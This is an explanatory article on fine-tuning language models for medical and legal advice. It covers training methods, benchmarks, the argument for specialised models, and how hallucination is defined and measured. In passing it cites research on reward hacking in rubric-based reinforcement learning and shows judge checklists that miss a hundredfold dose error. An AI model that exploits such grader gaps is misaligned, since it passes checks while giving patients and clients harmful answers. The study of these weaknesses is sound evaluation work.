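# Reliability of language models fine-tuned for medical and legal questions

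## How a language model is fine-tuned to answer medical or legal questions

A language model is a computer program that continues text. A developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, and fine-tuning is any further training that changes the model after that. People use language models to draft letters, write code or answer questions, including some they would otherwise have taken to a doctor or a lawyer. Mistakes about drugs or court deadlines can do serious harm, so developers have fine-tuned many models on medical or legal material, hoping to reduce such mistakes. How well this works depends partly on what each kind of training changes inside the model.

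A model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. Software splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights in a long series of calculations to give every token in the model's vocabulary a probability. The software picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. It doesn't look up facts, and the weights contain no table of drugs or statute book. If the model recommends the right antibiotic, it does so because training gave that name a high probability after the preceding words. The same calculations can produce a wrong name in equally fluent prose.

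In a medical question from a set of US licensing-exam questions, a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, with no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The candidate must choose between ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin, and the expected answer is nitrofurantoin. An invented legal question concerns a limitation period, the time within which a claimant must sue. A supplier in England signed an ordinary contract in January 2020, and the customer never made the payment due on 1 March 2021. In June 2026 the supplier asks whether it can still sue. It can, because the six years allowed run from the missed payment. Someone who counted from the signature would wrongly conclude that time ran out in January 2026.

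Developers start from an existing model, called the base model. Often it is a chat model whose maker has published its weights, so it already follows instructions and was trained on some medical and legal text. Developers then apply one or more of three kinds of fine-tuning.

### Continued pre-training

Continued pre-training uses running text from the field, without questions or marked answers. For the pregnant patient, the training example could be the passage that *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (2023) presents alongside this exam question. The passage briefly explains why urinary infections are more worrying in pregnancy and names cephalexin and nitrofurantoin as the usual drugs. For the supplier, it could be section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, which bars an action on a simple contract after "six years from the date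 on which the cause of action accrued".

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next. Written as a quantity to minimise, the next-word loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of the text, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the model has processed the passage as far as "cephalexin or" and gives "nitrofurantoin" (treated here as one token) a probability of 0.05. That token adds about 3.0 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.6, it adds about 0.5. The formula has no term for importance. A wrong drug name costs the model no more than an equally improbable comma.

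*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of this stage as getting the model to internalise specialised information that later training can build on. At this stage, EHR-R1, a medical model covered in the survey, was trained on 3.5 million patient records, and Thomson, a model for legal, tax and news work, was trained on 200 billion tokens (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). Roughly a third of Thomson's data was documents from the field, a third was machine-written rephrasings of those documents, and a third was general text, included to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

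### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a question with the answer the developer wants. *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024) presents the pregnancy question as an instruction to act as a medical expert and return only the chosen option, followed by the case, its four drugs, and the answer "(D) Nitrofurantoin". *Eir* (2024), which describes a family of Thai medical models, pairs the same question with a worked answer that considers each drug in turn and rules out doxycycline because it can harm the fetus's bones and teeth. A legal example would pair the supplier's facts with either a bare "yes" or a series of steps: the claim is on a simple contract, the period is six years, it began with the missed payment, so it ends in March 2027.

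The loss is usually the one above, but summed over only the tokens of the answer. The model therefore learns to imitate the answers, and it follows their form closely, whether they are single letters or worked steps. It is harder to tell how far the model also learns new facts, since it can lower its loss on the supplier's case by learning to answer in four steps without getting any better at finding the date.

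Ren and colleagues treat training answers written or checked by medical experts as the gold standard, but these are expensive, and developers more often have a stronger model generate the answers. The model being fine-tuned is then also trained on any mistakes in them. Chen and colleagues, however, left out a separate supervised stage because they found that it changes a model's behaviour too aggressively. They instead trained on pairs of better and worse answers, with a smaller element of imitation.

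### Reinforcement learning on rubrics

For the third kind, the developer supplies a question and a checklist (a rubric) but no example answer. The model writes several answers, and training makes it more likely to write answers like those that score well on the rubric. This suits open questions, which have many acceptable answers.

Suppose the pregnant woman writes in herself. It burns when she urinates, she has some doxycycline left over from last year, and she wants to know if she can take it. A checklist for her message might look like this, with invented points:

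| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises against the doxycycline because of the risk to the fetus | +4 |
| Tells her to ask her doctor for a drug considered safe at this stage, such as nitrofurantoin | +3 |
| Warns that fever or pain in the side may mean a kidney infection, which needs hospital treatment | +3 |
| Tells her the doxycycline is safe | −8 |

The third item reflects the advice in Merck Manuals' *Urinary Tract Infection in Pregnancy* to begin treating a kidney infection with hospital admission and intravenous antibiotics.

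A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the reward is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive points. An answer that meets the first three criteria earns 10/10, or 1.0. One that omits the kidney warning earns 0.7, and one that only advises against the doxycycline earns 0.4. An answer that gives the kidney warning but calls the doxycycline safe earns (3 − 8)/10, or −0.5.

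A common family of training methods then compares the answers with one another. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For these four answers, the average score is 0.4 and the values of $A_i$ are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training makes the tokens of the first two answers more probable and those of the dangerous answer less probable. If all four answers had scored the same, every $A_i$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. This training therefore mostly redistributes probability among answers the model can already produce, and it cannot reward an answer that names a suitable drug if the model never gives one.

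A legal checklist works the same way. In the supplier's case, a grader could give points for stating the six-year period, counting it from the missed payment, and asking whether the contract was made as a deed, which would extend the period to twelve years. The grader could deduct points for telling the supplier it is too late to claim. Current legal training uses much longer tasks. The legal software company Harvey trained its model Tenet by having it work through whole client files and grading each resulting document on about 50 criteria.

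The main weakness of checklists is that an answer can satisfy one and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that a judge with no documents to consult cannot reliably verify whether a legal answer is correct, so they use checklists to score the quality of the reasoning and separate rewards, which compare claims with sources, to score correctness. Checklists are also expensive when experts write them. Developers increasingly have models write them instead, though *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites evidence of a persistent gap between model-written and expert-written checklists. Whoever writes the checklist, training on it does not penalize errors that its criteria don't cover.

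### Full-weight updates and LoRA

Any of the three kinds can change all the weights or only a small added set. A full-weight update lets every number in the model move, which needs a great deal of computer memory. The usual cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

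$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, $B$ is 4,096 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 4,096, so the developer trains about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. However, this restricts the changes that training can make to $W$, and a lower rank restricts them further.

Harvey trained Tenet with rank-64 adapters on Kimi K3, whereas Chen and colleagues updated all of Thomson's weights. In Chen and colleagues' early trials of continued pre-training, LoRA (low-rank adapters) protected the model's general abilities but reduced its adaptation to the field by about as much. Both are specialised models, meaning models whose weights have been fine-tuned for medicine or law.

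### Prompting and retrieval

Two other methods leave the weights alone and change only the text the model receives, which engineers call the prompt.

Prompting means writing better instructions or adding solved examples for the model to follow. The two layouts of the pregnancy question described above were used this way, as examples placed before a new question. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning about time, uses a prompt that lists the steps for working out a limitation period: identify the type of claim, find the length of the period, fix the day it starts, and check for events that suspend it. A developer could also train the model on these steps as a supervised answer, which would affect every later reply instead of only the reply to that prompt.

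In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model starts writing. The supplier's question would arrive together with section 5 of the Act, and the patient's with the passage on urinary infections. Continued pre-training would use the same text to adjust the model's weights, but the text itself would not be available when the question is asked. Retrieval includes the full passage in the prompt, so a reader can check the answer against it, and when Parliament amends the Act, somebody replaces one document. However, the search can return the wrong passage, and the model still composes its answer token by token and can depart from the passage it is given.

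Developers often combine these methods. A specialised model can also use retrieval, and some developers train their models specifically to search and cite sources.

### The recurring tests

Four sets of questions are common in this field. MedQA, the source of the pregnancy question, contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 of them in English for *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, and the best method they tried got 36.7% right. Scoring is simple because each question has one correct letter, but the exam writer has already supplied every fact the candidate needs.

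HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own checklist of criteria written by physicians. The criteria include sending someone to emergency care when necessary and responding properly when the facts are uncertain. A judge model scores each answer with positive and negative points, as in the example above. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that about 76% of the criteria concern the presence of something in an answer and 22.5% concern the absence of something. Researchers also train models on HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, used 4,000 of the conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. A good score after such training may partly reflect practice with checklists from the same group of physicians.

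LegalBench tests six types of legal reasoning with 162 mostly short tasks, such as putting a trademark into the right legal category. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is closer to an associate's daily work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in which a model gets a short instruction and a client's files and must produce a finished document.

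Results on such checklists can be reported as a rubric pass rate, the share of all criteria that the answers satisfy, or as an all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the answer satisfies every criterion. Grupen and colleagues chose the all-pass rate because they consider a report that includes only eight of ten risks materially incomplete. The two rates can differ greatly. One task in their study, on a company takeover, has 57 criteria, and a model that met each with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, would complete the task less than a third of the time.

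### Specialised models and specialist products

A specialist product is a tool that a company sells to doctors or lawyers. Besides a model, it normally includes a collection of documents, search software, standing instructions and a user interface. The model may be specialised, or it may be a general-purpose model that the company rents from its developer and uses without changing the weights. A careful prompt and retrieval from a good legal database are enough to make a tool built on an unmodified general model behave very differently from a public chatbot.

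A product's name is therefore a poor guide to the model behind it. Harvey sells software to law firms, but it presented Tenet as a research preview and spoke of bringing the work into production later, so results for Tenet are not results for the software lawyers were using at the time. A legal product may also beat a chatbot because of its document collection rather than its model. For this reason, Chen and colleagues report two comparisons separately. In the first, the models have identical prompts and tools. In the second, Thomson has licensed legal databases and a news feed, while its competitors have the open web. Only the first can isolate the effect of the weights, and it can isolate the effect of fine-tuning only if the competitor is the specialised model's own base model.

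## The argument for specialised models and its premises

Companies that sell AI to doctors often present their tools as safer or more reliable than general models, though Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, point out that outsiders have rarely tested such claims. For specialised models, a detailed defence comes from Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*. Kardos-Nyheim founded the start-up that became Thomson Reuters' model research team, and writes that in medicine and law "being nearly right is still wrong", with somebody other than the person who erred bearing the cost. Set out in steps, the argument is:

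1. General models make too many mistakes on medical and legal questions, given what a mistake can cost.
2. They make them because they lack knowledge of the field or the habits of its professionals, such as checking whether a patient is pregnant before naming a drug.
3. Fine-tuning supplies the knowledge and the habits without spoiling the model's other abilities.
4. The improvement appears in the questions people really ask, as well as in tests.

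So a specialised model is the more dependable adviser.

The conclusion that the specialised model is more dependable does not specify the comparison. If the premises are true, the specialised model is more dependable than its own base model. But a hospital or law firm usually chooses between the specialised model and the best general model it can rent, which may be far more dependable than that base model.

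### What would support or refute each premise

Premise 1 depends partly on how many errors are tolerable. It would gain support if experts found that current general models give harmful answers to realistic questions more often than the doctors, lawyers or reference works people would otherwise consult. It would fail if the models' error rates had fallen to the level of those sources. General models change quickly, so an error rate measured in 2023 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The rate also depends on what researchers count as an error.

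A general model that fails from memory but succeeds when given the relevant text would be evidence for premise 2. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), found something close to this. When Google's general model Gemma and its medical version MedGemma worked from memory, judge models rated MedGemma's conclusions higher. When both received source material, neither experts nor judge models found a significant difference. Gemma apparently lacked some knowledge, but retrieval made up for it about as well as fine-tuning did. Premise 2 would be wrong if general models made the same mistakes even when given the correct text. It would also be wrong if a better prompt were enough to get the right answer, because the model would already have had the knowledge.

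Premise 3 requires matched comparisons, which test a specialised model against its own base under equal conditions, both inside and outside the field. Results inside the field are mixed. Ren and colleagues report relative gains of about 17% and 20% over the base models for two medical models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B. But in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat a medical version, UltraMedical, on both tasks involving medical jargon. UltraMedical tended to treat any term in a clinical setting as specialist vocabulary, a bias that the medical training seems to have introduced.

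A loss of general ability would also count against premise 3. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) suggests forgetting as a possible reason why MediChat-LLaMA 3, a medical model, scored 0.59 on a diagnosis test on which LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 0.80. However, LLaMA 3 is an older base than LLaMA 3.1, which may explain part of the gap. Kardos-Nyheim accepts that forgetting is a real danger that no known remedy fully solves, and cites research in which models mainly lost the ability to follow instructions. That would be a serious loss for a lawyer, whose work has to respect a format, a jurisdiction and a client's standing preferences.

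The right test of premise 4 uses questions from real patients or clients and expert graders who don't know which model wrote which answer. The premise fails if the specialised model beats its base on exams but not on this test. Evidence that the specialised model improves outcomes for patients or clients would be stronger still, but hardly anyone has collected it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems, general or specialised, improves patient outcomes.

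### Early medical models and Med-PaLM

The argument for specialised models was persuasive in 2022 because small models did much better with medical training. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) lists scores on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions where guessing among four options gives 25%. GPT-Neo, a general model with 2.7 billion weights, got 33.3%. PubMedGPT, a model of the same size trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, got 50.3%. Even PubMedBERT, with about 100 million weights, got 38.1%. But PubMedGPT was not built on a general model, so its lead is evidence for training on medical text and only weak evidence about fine-tuning a model already trained on a wide range of text.

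The same paper contained the first sign of a weakness in the argument for specialised models. Google's Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion weights and no separate medical training, scored 67.6%. The researchers prompted it with solved examples, had it reason in steps, sampled 11 answers to each question and took the most common one.

They built Med-PaLM, the medical version, for a different purpose, because Flan-PaLM's long answers to ordinary health questions were often poor. Clinicians wrote model answers, and training on them adjusted a short string of numbers placed in front of every prompt. The weights stayed frozen, so Med-PaLM is only loosely a fine-tuned model. In the journal version, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues' *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), the training set has 65 examples, and clinicians compared answers to 140 consumer questions without knowing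 their source:

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contained inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

This is good early evidence for premise 4, since the questions came from the public and the two models shared the same weights. It also supports the part of premise 2 about professional habits. Sixty-five examples can't contain much medical knowledge, so the training must mostly have changed how the model used what it had already learned. But only one clinician rated each answer. Med-PaLM also did slightly worse on the measure in the last row, which the researchers attribute to its having learned to give more detailed answers, which omit less but leave more room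 for mistakes. The training seems to have made no difference on the exam, since a later Google paper gives Med-PaLM's MedQA score as 67.2%.

### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

That later paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), introduced Med-PaLM 2 and reported a record MedQA score of 86.5%. This time Google changed the model's weights, training mostly on exam questions, including 10,178 from MedQA. The record came from a variant trained only on MedQA, while the main model scored 85.4%.

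Med-PaLM 2's 19-point gain over Med-PaLM is hard to attribute to its medical training, because Google also switched to a stronger base model, PaLM 2, and to a prompting method that called the model 44 times per question. The main comparison has no score for PaLM 2 without the medical training. It does include GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of OpenAI's general model, which scored 86.1% when given five solved examples. Med-PaLM 2's best variant answered about five more of the test's 1,273 questions correctly.

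Med-PaLM 2 had stronger results on long answers. Physicians rated its answers against other physicians' answers to the same 1,066 consumer questions, and preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, where Med-PaLM had also been weak. The study compared Med-PaLM 2 with physicians and with Med-PaLM, but not with PaLM 2, so it couldn't show how much the medical training had added.

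Six months later Microsoft researchers passed Med-PaLM 2 without training GPT-4 on anything. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, called their method Medprompt. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers the benchmark's training questions, writing out its reasoning, and the software keeps only the examples it got right.
2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar kept examples and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
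3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

GPT-4 scored 90.2% this way, against 81.4% with five fixed examples. It got 9.8% of the answers wrong, 27% fewer than the 13.5% that Med-PaLM 2's best variant got wrong. The researchers had set aside a fifth of the questions in each of their nine medical datasets until the end, and GPT-4 did no worse on those. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning examples that clinicians had written for Google's models, and 86.9% with examples it had written itself.

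Medprompt seriously weakened premise 2, at least for exam questions. GPT-4 evidently had most of the knowledge already, and it did better without the experts' way of setting out a problem. The method isn't specific to medicine, and it also raised GPT-4's scores on other professional exams, including one in law.

The Medprompt result was much weaker evidence against fine-tuning as such. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models, and the Microsoft researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4 to see whether it would do better still. Medprompt also used medical exam data, putting in its prompts the same kind of training questions that Google had used to fine-tune PaLM 2. The Microsoft researchers thought fine-tuning might add to what prompting achieves, and warned that their scores did not demonstrate value in real medical practice.

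All these scores are now out of date. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model trained to reason before answering, got 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five solved examples to the prompt made its performance worse, so part of Medprompt had become counterproductive within a year. In 2026 a version of Google's Gemini reached 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Scores this high leave little room to measure a benefit from medical training on MedQA.

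### Will general models absorb professional work?

Medprompt and o1-preview fit a broader view that general models will take over professional work as they improve and that nobody needs to train a separate model for it. Kardos-Nyheim recalls this as the consensus of 2022 and 2023, when it seemed sensible for a small company to build software around other people's models and wait. Ghassemi holds a moderate version of this view. She told Spichak that once general models are large and complex enough to take in data from specialist fields, they often outperform smaller purpose-built ones.

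There is good evidence for this in medicine. Google's PaLM, the model behind Flan-PaLM, scored 25.7% on MedQA with 8 billion weights and 58.9% with 540 billion, without medical fine-tuning in either case. Small general models can also do well. When Ren and colleagues compared models across several medical benchmarks in 2026, Qwen3-8B, a small general model, had the best average, and the even smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking beat several larger medical models.

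A developer can respond by repeating the fine-tuning on a newer base model. Thomson Reuters has changed the base model for Thomson close to half a dozen times, according to the legal technology site LawNext. This lets a specialised model benefit from general progress, but the fine-tuning has to improve on each new base again, and the new base may already do well what the old one did badly.

Kardos-Nyheim's main reply is that greater ability won't by itself make a model trustworthy. On this account, professionals need correct answers that somebody can check, and producing them is "a separate research problem requiring different evidence". For example, a complete report covers everything a good answer should contain, but it may lack what the company calls factuality, or groundedness, which means that the report's own citations support its claims. A strong general model with web access can find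 nearly all the relevant law and still cite a case for a proposition that the case doesn't support.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't establish that getting checkable answers requires fine-tuning. A better document collection or a separate program that checks citations might work as well. In the test Kardos-Nyheim cites, only Thomson had access to Thomson Reuters' legal databases, which could account for its lead. The company maintains that training produces gains "that content access alone does not", as quoted in Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups*. In another in-house test, described by LawNext, Thomson also did better when every model had the company's content, but it was compared with other companies' models, not with its own base model. The two sides disagree about whether general models, given the same sources, will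 keep citing them less accurately than specialised ones as both improve. Testing successive generations of models could settle this.

### Motives other than accuracy

A specialised model that is no more accurate than its rivals can still be worth building, for example because it costs less per query. According to Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson*, the company's product for lawyers, CoCounsel, can ask up to 100 questions about each of up to 10,000 documents, which means up to a million answers. A small model that does this one task as well as a large one could save a lot of money, and fine-tuning may be what makes the small model good enough. LawNext reports that Thomson cost about $40 million over two years, of which only $450,000 went on the final training run.

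Fine-tuning matters less for privacy, because the benefit comes from running the model locally. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers needn't send patient records to another company, and a law firm can protect client files in the same way. Both could do this with an unmodified model whose weights are published.

Ownership is a similar case. A company that rents a model depends on its supplier's prices and plans, and Kardos-Nyheim says customers were asking what they could do if the ability they most needed was "on nobody's roadmap". Owning the weights removes much of that dependence and lets the company work on the missing ability through fine-tuning. Some law firms have told Thomson Reuters they would like to fine-tune Thomson on their own data.

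Some buyers also want to see a model's reasoning. Suppliers of rented models may show only a summary of the steps before an answer, while buyers who run a model themselves can record every token it produces. A doctor could then notice that the model hadn't accounted for a patient's pregnancy. However, the written steps don't always reflect how the model arrived at its answer, and buyers can also record them from an untuned model with published weights.

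The last motive, poor coverage of some languages and legal systems, is premise 2 on a smaller scale. Ren and colleagues found that most models struggled on a Chinese medical benchmark, probably because their training text was mainly English. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* lists support for less-resourced languages among the remaining difficulties of medical models, and *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) examines medical training for German. The need for such training varies with the language. In 2024, without special training, o1-preview scored 98.2% on 275 Japanese-language questions from a recent Japanese medical licensing exam, but models have far more Japanese text to learn from than Thai or Swahili.

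In law, a small jurisdiction can cause the same difficulty without any change of language. The English supplier from the earlier example could still sue in June 2026 because the limit was six years. Under Scots law the limit is normally five years, so the claim would have expired that March. A model whose training data contains the English rule far more often than the Scottish one may well give the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on Scottish material or putting the Scottish statute in the prompt might correct it.

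## What counts as a hallucination in a medical or legal answer

Premise 1, that general models make too many mistakes, depends on what counts as a mistake. Many published error rates are hallucination rates, but "hallucination" has no agreed meaning. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected examples from companies that sell legal research tools. One Thomson Reuters executive defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", while another seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, in answer to every question, even when the case was irrelevant.

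### A test in two parts

Magesh and colleagues use a stricter test. A grader first checks whether the answer is correct, and one false statement makes it incorrect. The grader then labels a correct answer grounded if its main claims cite relevant documents that support them, misgrounded if the cited documents don't support them, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. An answer is a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete because they assert nothing false.

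Every hallucination is an error, but an answer can have other faults, such as being too vague to act on or recommending a poor negotiating tactic without misstating the law. A false statement counts as a hallucination however it came about. For example, if a model counts the English supplier's six years from the signature and so gives the false answer that the claim has expired, that is a hallucination, though most people would call it a miscalculation. Some writers use the word only for pure invention. That distinction is useful to a developer, since invention and miscalculation may need different remedies, but a grader who has only the answer often can't tell which occurred.

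The definition doesn't cover omissions. Magesh and colleagues mark an answer as correct if what it says is true, even if it doesn't fully address the question. A reply that gives the supplier the six-year rule but doesn't ask whether the contract was a deed would count as correct.

Outdated advice counts as a hallucination, because the grader compares the answer with the facts at the time of the question. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes answers that are unfaithful to the prompt, to the model's training text, or to the world. An answer that repeats a repealed statute may be faithful to the training text and still be false, while a novel legal argument may have no basis in that text and be just what the lawyer wanted. Both *Large Legal Fictions* and the study by Magesh and colleagues therefore count only departures from the facts of the world, though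 the latter also checks citations.

### Six hard examples

| The answer | Is it correct? | Does its source support it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a case that does not exist | No | There is no source | Hallucination |
| Cites a real case for the opposite of what the court held | No | No | Hallucination |
| Relies on a real case that a court has since overruled | No | Only as history | Hallucination |
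| States the right rule and cites an irrelevant case | Yes | No | Hallucination (misgrounded) |
| Gives a drug dose that a regulator has since lowered | No | An old leaflet might | Hallucination |
| Describes a drug accurately but leaves out that this patient must not take it | Yes, as far as it goes | Yes | Omission |

Magesh and colleagues give examples of similar legal faults from real tools. GPT-4 made up a statutory provision, and Westlaw's research tool made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The Westlaw tool also stated that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had treated collateral passed to a lender as a return of part of the loan, when the court had held the opposite. They illustrate an irrelevant citation with a hypothetical answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

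An answer that relies on overruled law is harder to classify. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The tool linked to a real case that described the old test and had not itself been overturned. Many computer scientists would call this answer grounded because it reflects the document that the search returned. Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" to mean based on the law that governs the question, so they don't count a faithful summary of the wrong document as grounded.

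An answer can also be false because it gives an outdated dose. In 2013 the US drug regulator halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg. A model that recommends 10 mg to a woman today may be repeating thousands of older documents that were accurate when written, but its answer is false. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that leading models still sometimes recommend banned drugs.

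Whether the missing contraindication (a reason why a particular patient must not have a treatment) counts as a hallucination depends on the answer's wording. If the model tells the pregnant patient from the earlier example that doxycycline is suitable for her, that is false and counts as a hallucination. If it tells her only that doxycycline can treat some urinary infections and how often people take it, every sentence may be true, and a grader who checks them one by one would find nothing to mark as false. One could still argue that giving a patient instructions for a drug implies that it is safe for her.

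This omission is probably the most harmful of the six, because there is no suspicious sentence to check and the patient is unlikely to know that a warning is missing. A model could therefore have a very low hallucination rate, by this definition, and still give dangerous advice. A wrong dose can injure someone directly, although a pharmacist may notice it. Lawyers have put invented cases in court filings, but a search of any legal database exposes them. Magesh and colleagues consider a misused real case potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because the reader has to understand the case and compare it with the claim. The irrelevant citation does the least damage, since the rule is right.

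### Broader definitions in medicine

Medical researchers often widen the definition of hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content as hallucination. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, start from a narrower definition, convincing answers that are factually incorrect, but their list of 13 error types goes well beyond it. The list includes invented evidence, wrong doses and wrong diagnoses, but also omitting a critical step, failing to ask for necessary information, and sending someone to hospital unnecessarily.

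The broad list has some clinical support. Farrow and colleagues had a model insert one error of a chosen type into an answer, then asked 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, to judge 117 of the resulting pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer thought the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. However, the two reviewers of each pair agreed only 69.2% of the time, so even clinicians differ about which errors matter.

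Farrow and colleagues mainly tested whether checklist scores, such as those of HealthBench, fall when an answer contains such an error. Often the scores didn't change. In one illustration, the same judge and checklist gave indistinguishable scores to a safe answer and to one with a hundredfold error in the dose. A separate experiment used detailed checklists, most of whose criteria named specific facts, to score 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer scored higher about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Without the criteria that checked facts, this fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The study doesn't estimate how often models make such errors unprompted, since it tested answers that contained deliberate ones.

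### Measured rates in legal research

Dahl and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of hallucination in legal answers. They asked four general models about random cases from each level of the US federal courts. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what the court decided and how the case related to another. The models had no documents to consult. On questions with a checkable answer, ChatGPT running GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases and often accepted false assumptions in a question.

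In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three products that can consult documents (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They had registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not later pick the ones that suited a conclusion. They graded the answers by hand, and another grader who had not seen their labels agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

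Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI on a similar share, and the Westlaw tool on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete replies to 62% of the questions. Roughly half of its other answers contained a hallucination. The Westlaw tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4, wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so had more opportunities to include a false statement. Retrieval did not eliminate hallucination in these specialist products, but the results are not evidence about fine-tuning.

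The models tested in both studies are now several generations old. More recently, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) examined eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is a common name for answering with retrieval. The 317 questions concerned the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in English, and a national civil code in French. Software split each answer into separate claims and checked whether the evidence supported them.

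The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code to 48.3% for Llama with search by meaning on the GDPR. Most faulty answers had only one such claim. Even GPT-5 came out more than a year ago, so the best current models may well have lower rates.

The rates depended heavily on the questions. Das and colleagues repeated the test on 142 new questions handwritten by a legal expert. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate on the civil code, at 8.3%, but its rate on the new questions was 33.8%, compared with 8.5% for GPT-4 with the other search method. GPT models again did better than Llama overall, as the researchers emphasise, but a buyer choosing between the GPT systems would have reached opposite conclusions from the two sets.

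Questions with a false premise were often the hardest. One was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. It doesn't, but many systems answered as if it did. On the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated on 30.8% of those with a false premise and 15.6% of general research questions. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, had found the products most accurate on false-premise questions, though they had only 22 of them. The difficulty probably depends on how obviously wrong the premise is. One premise in their study was that a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

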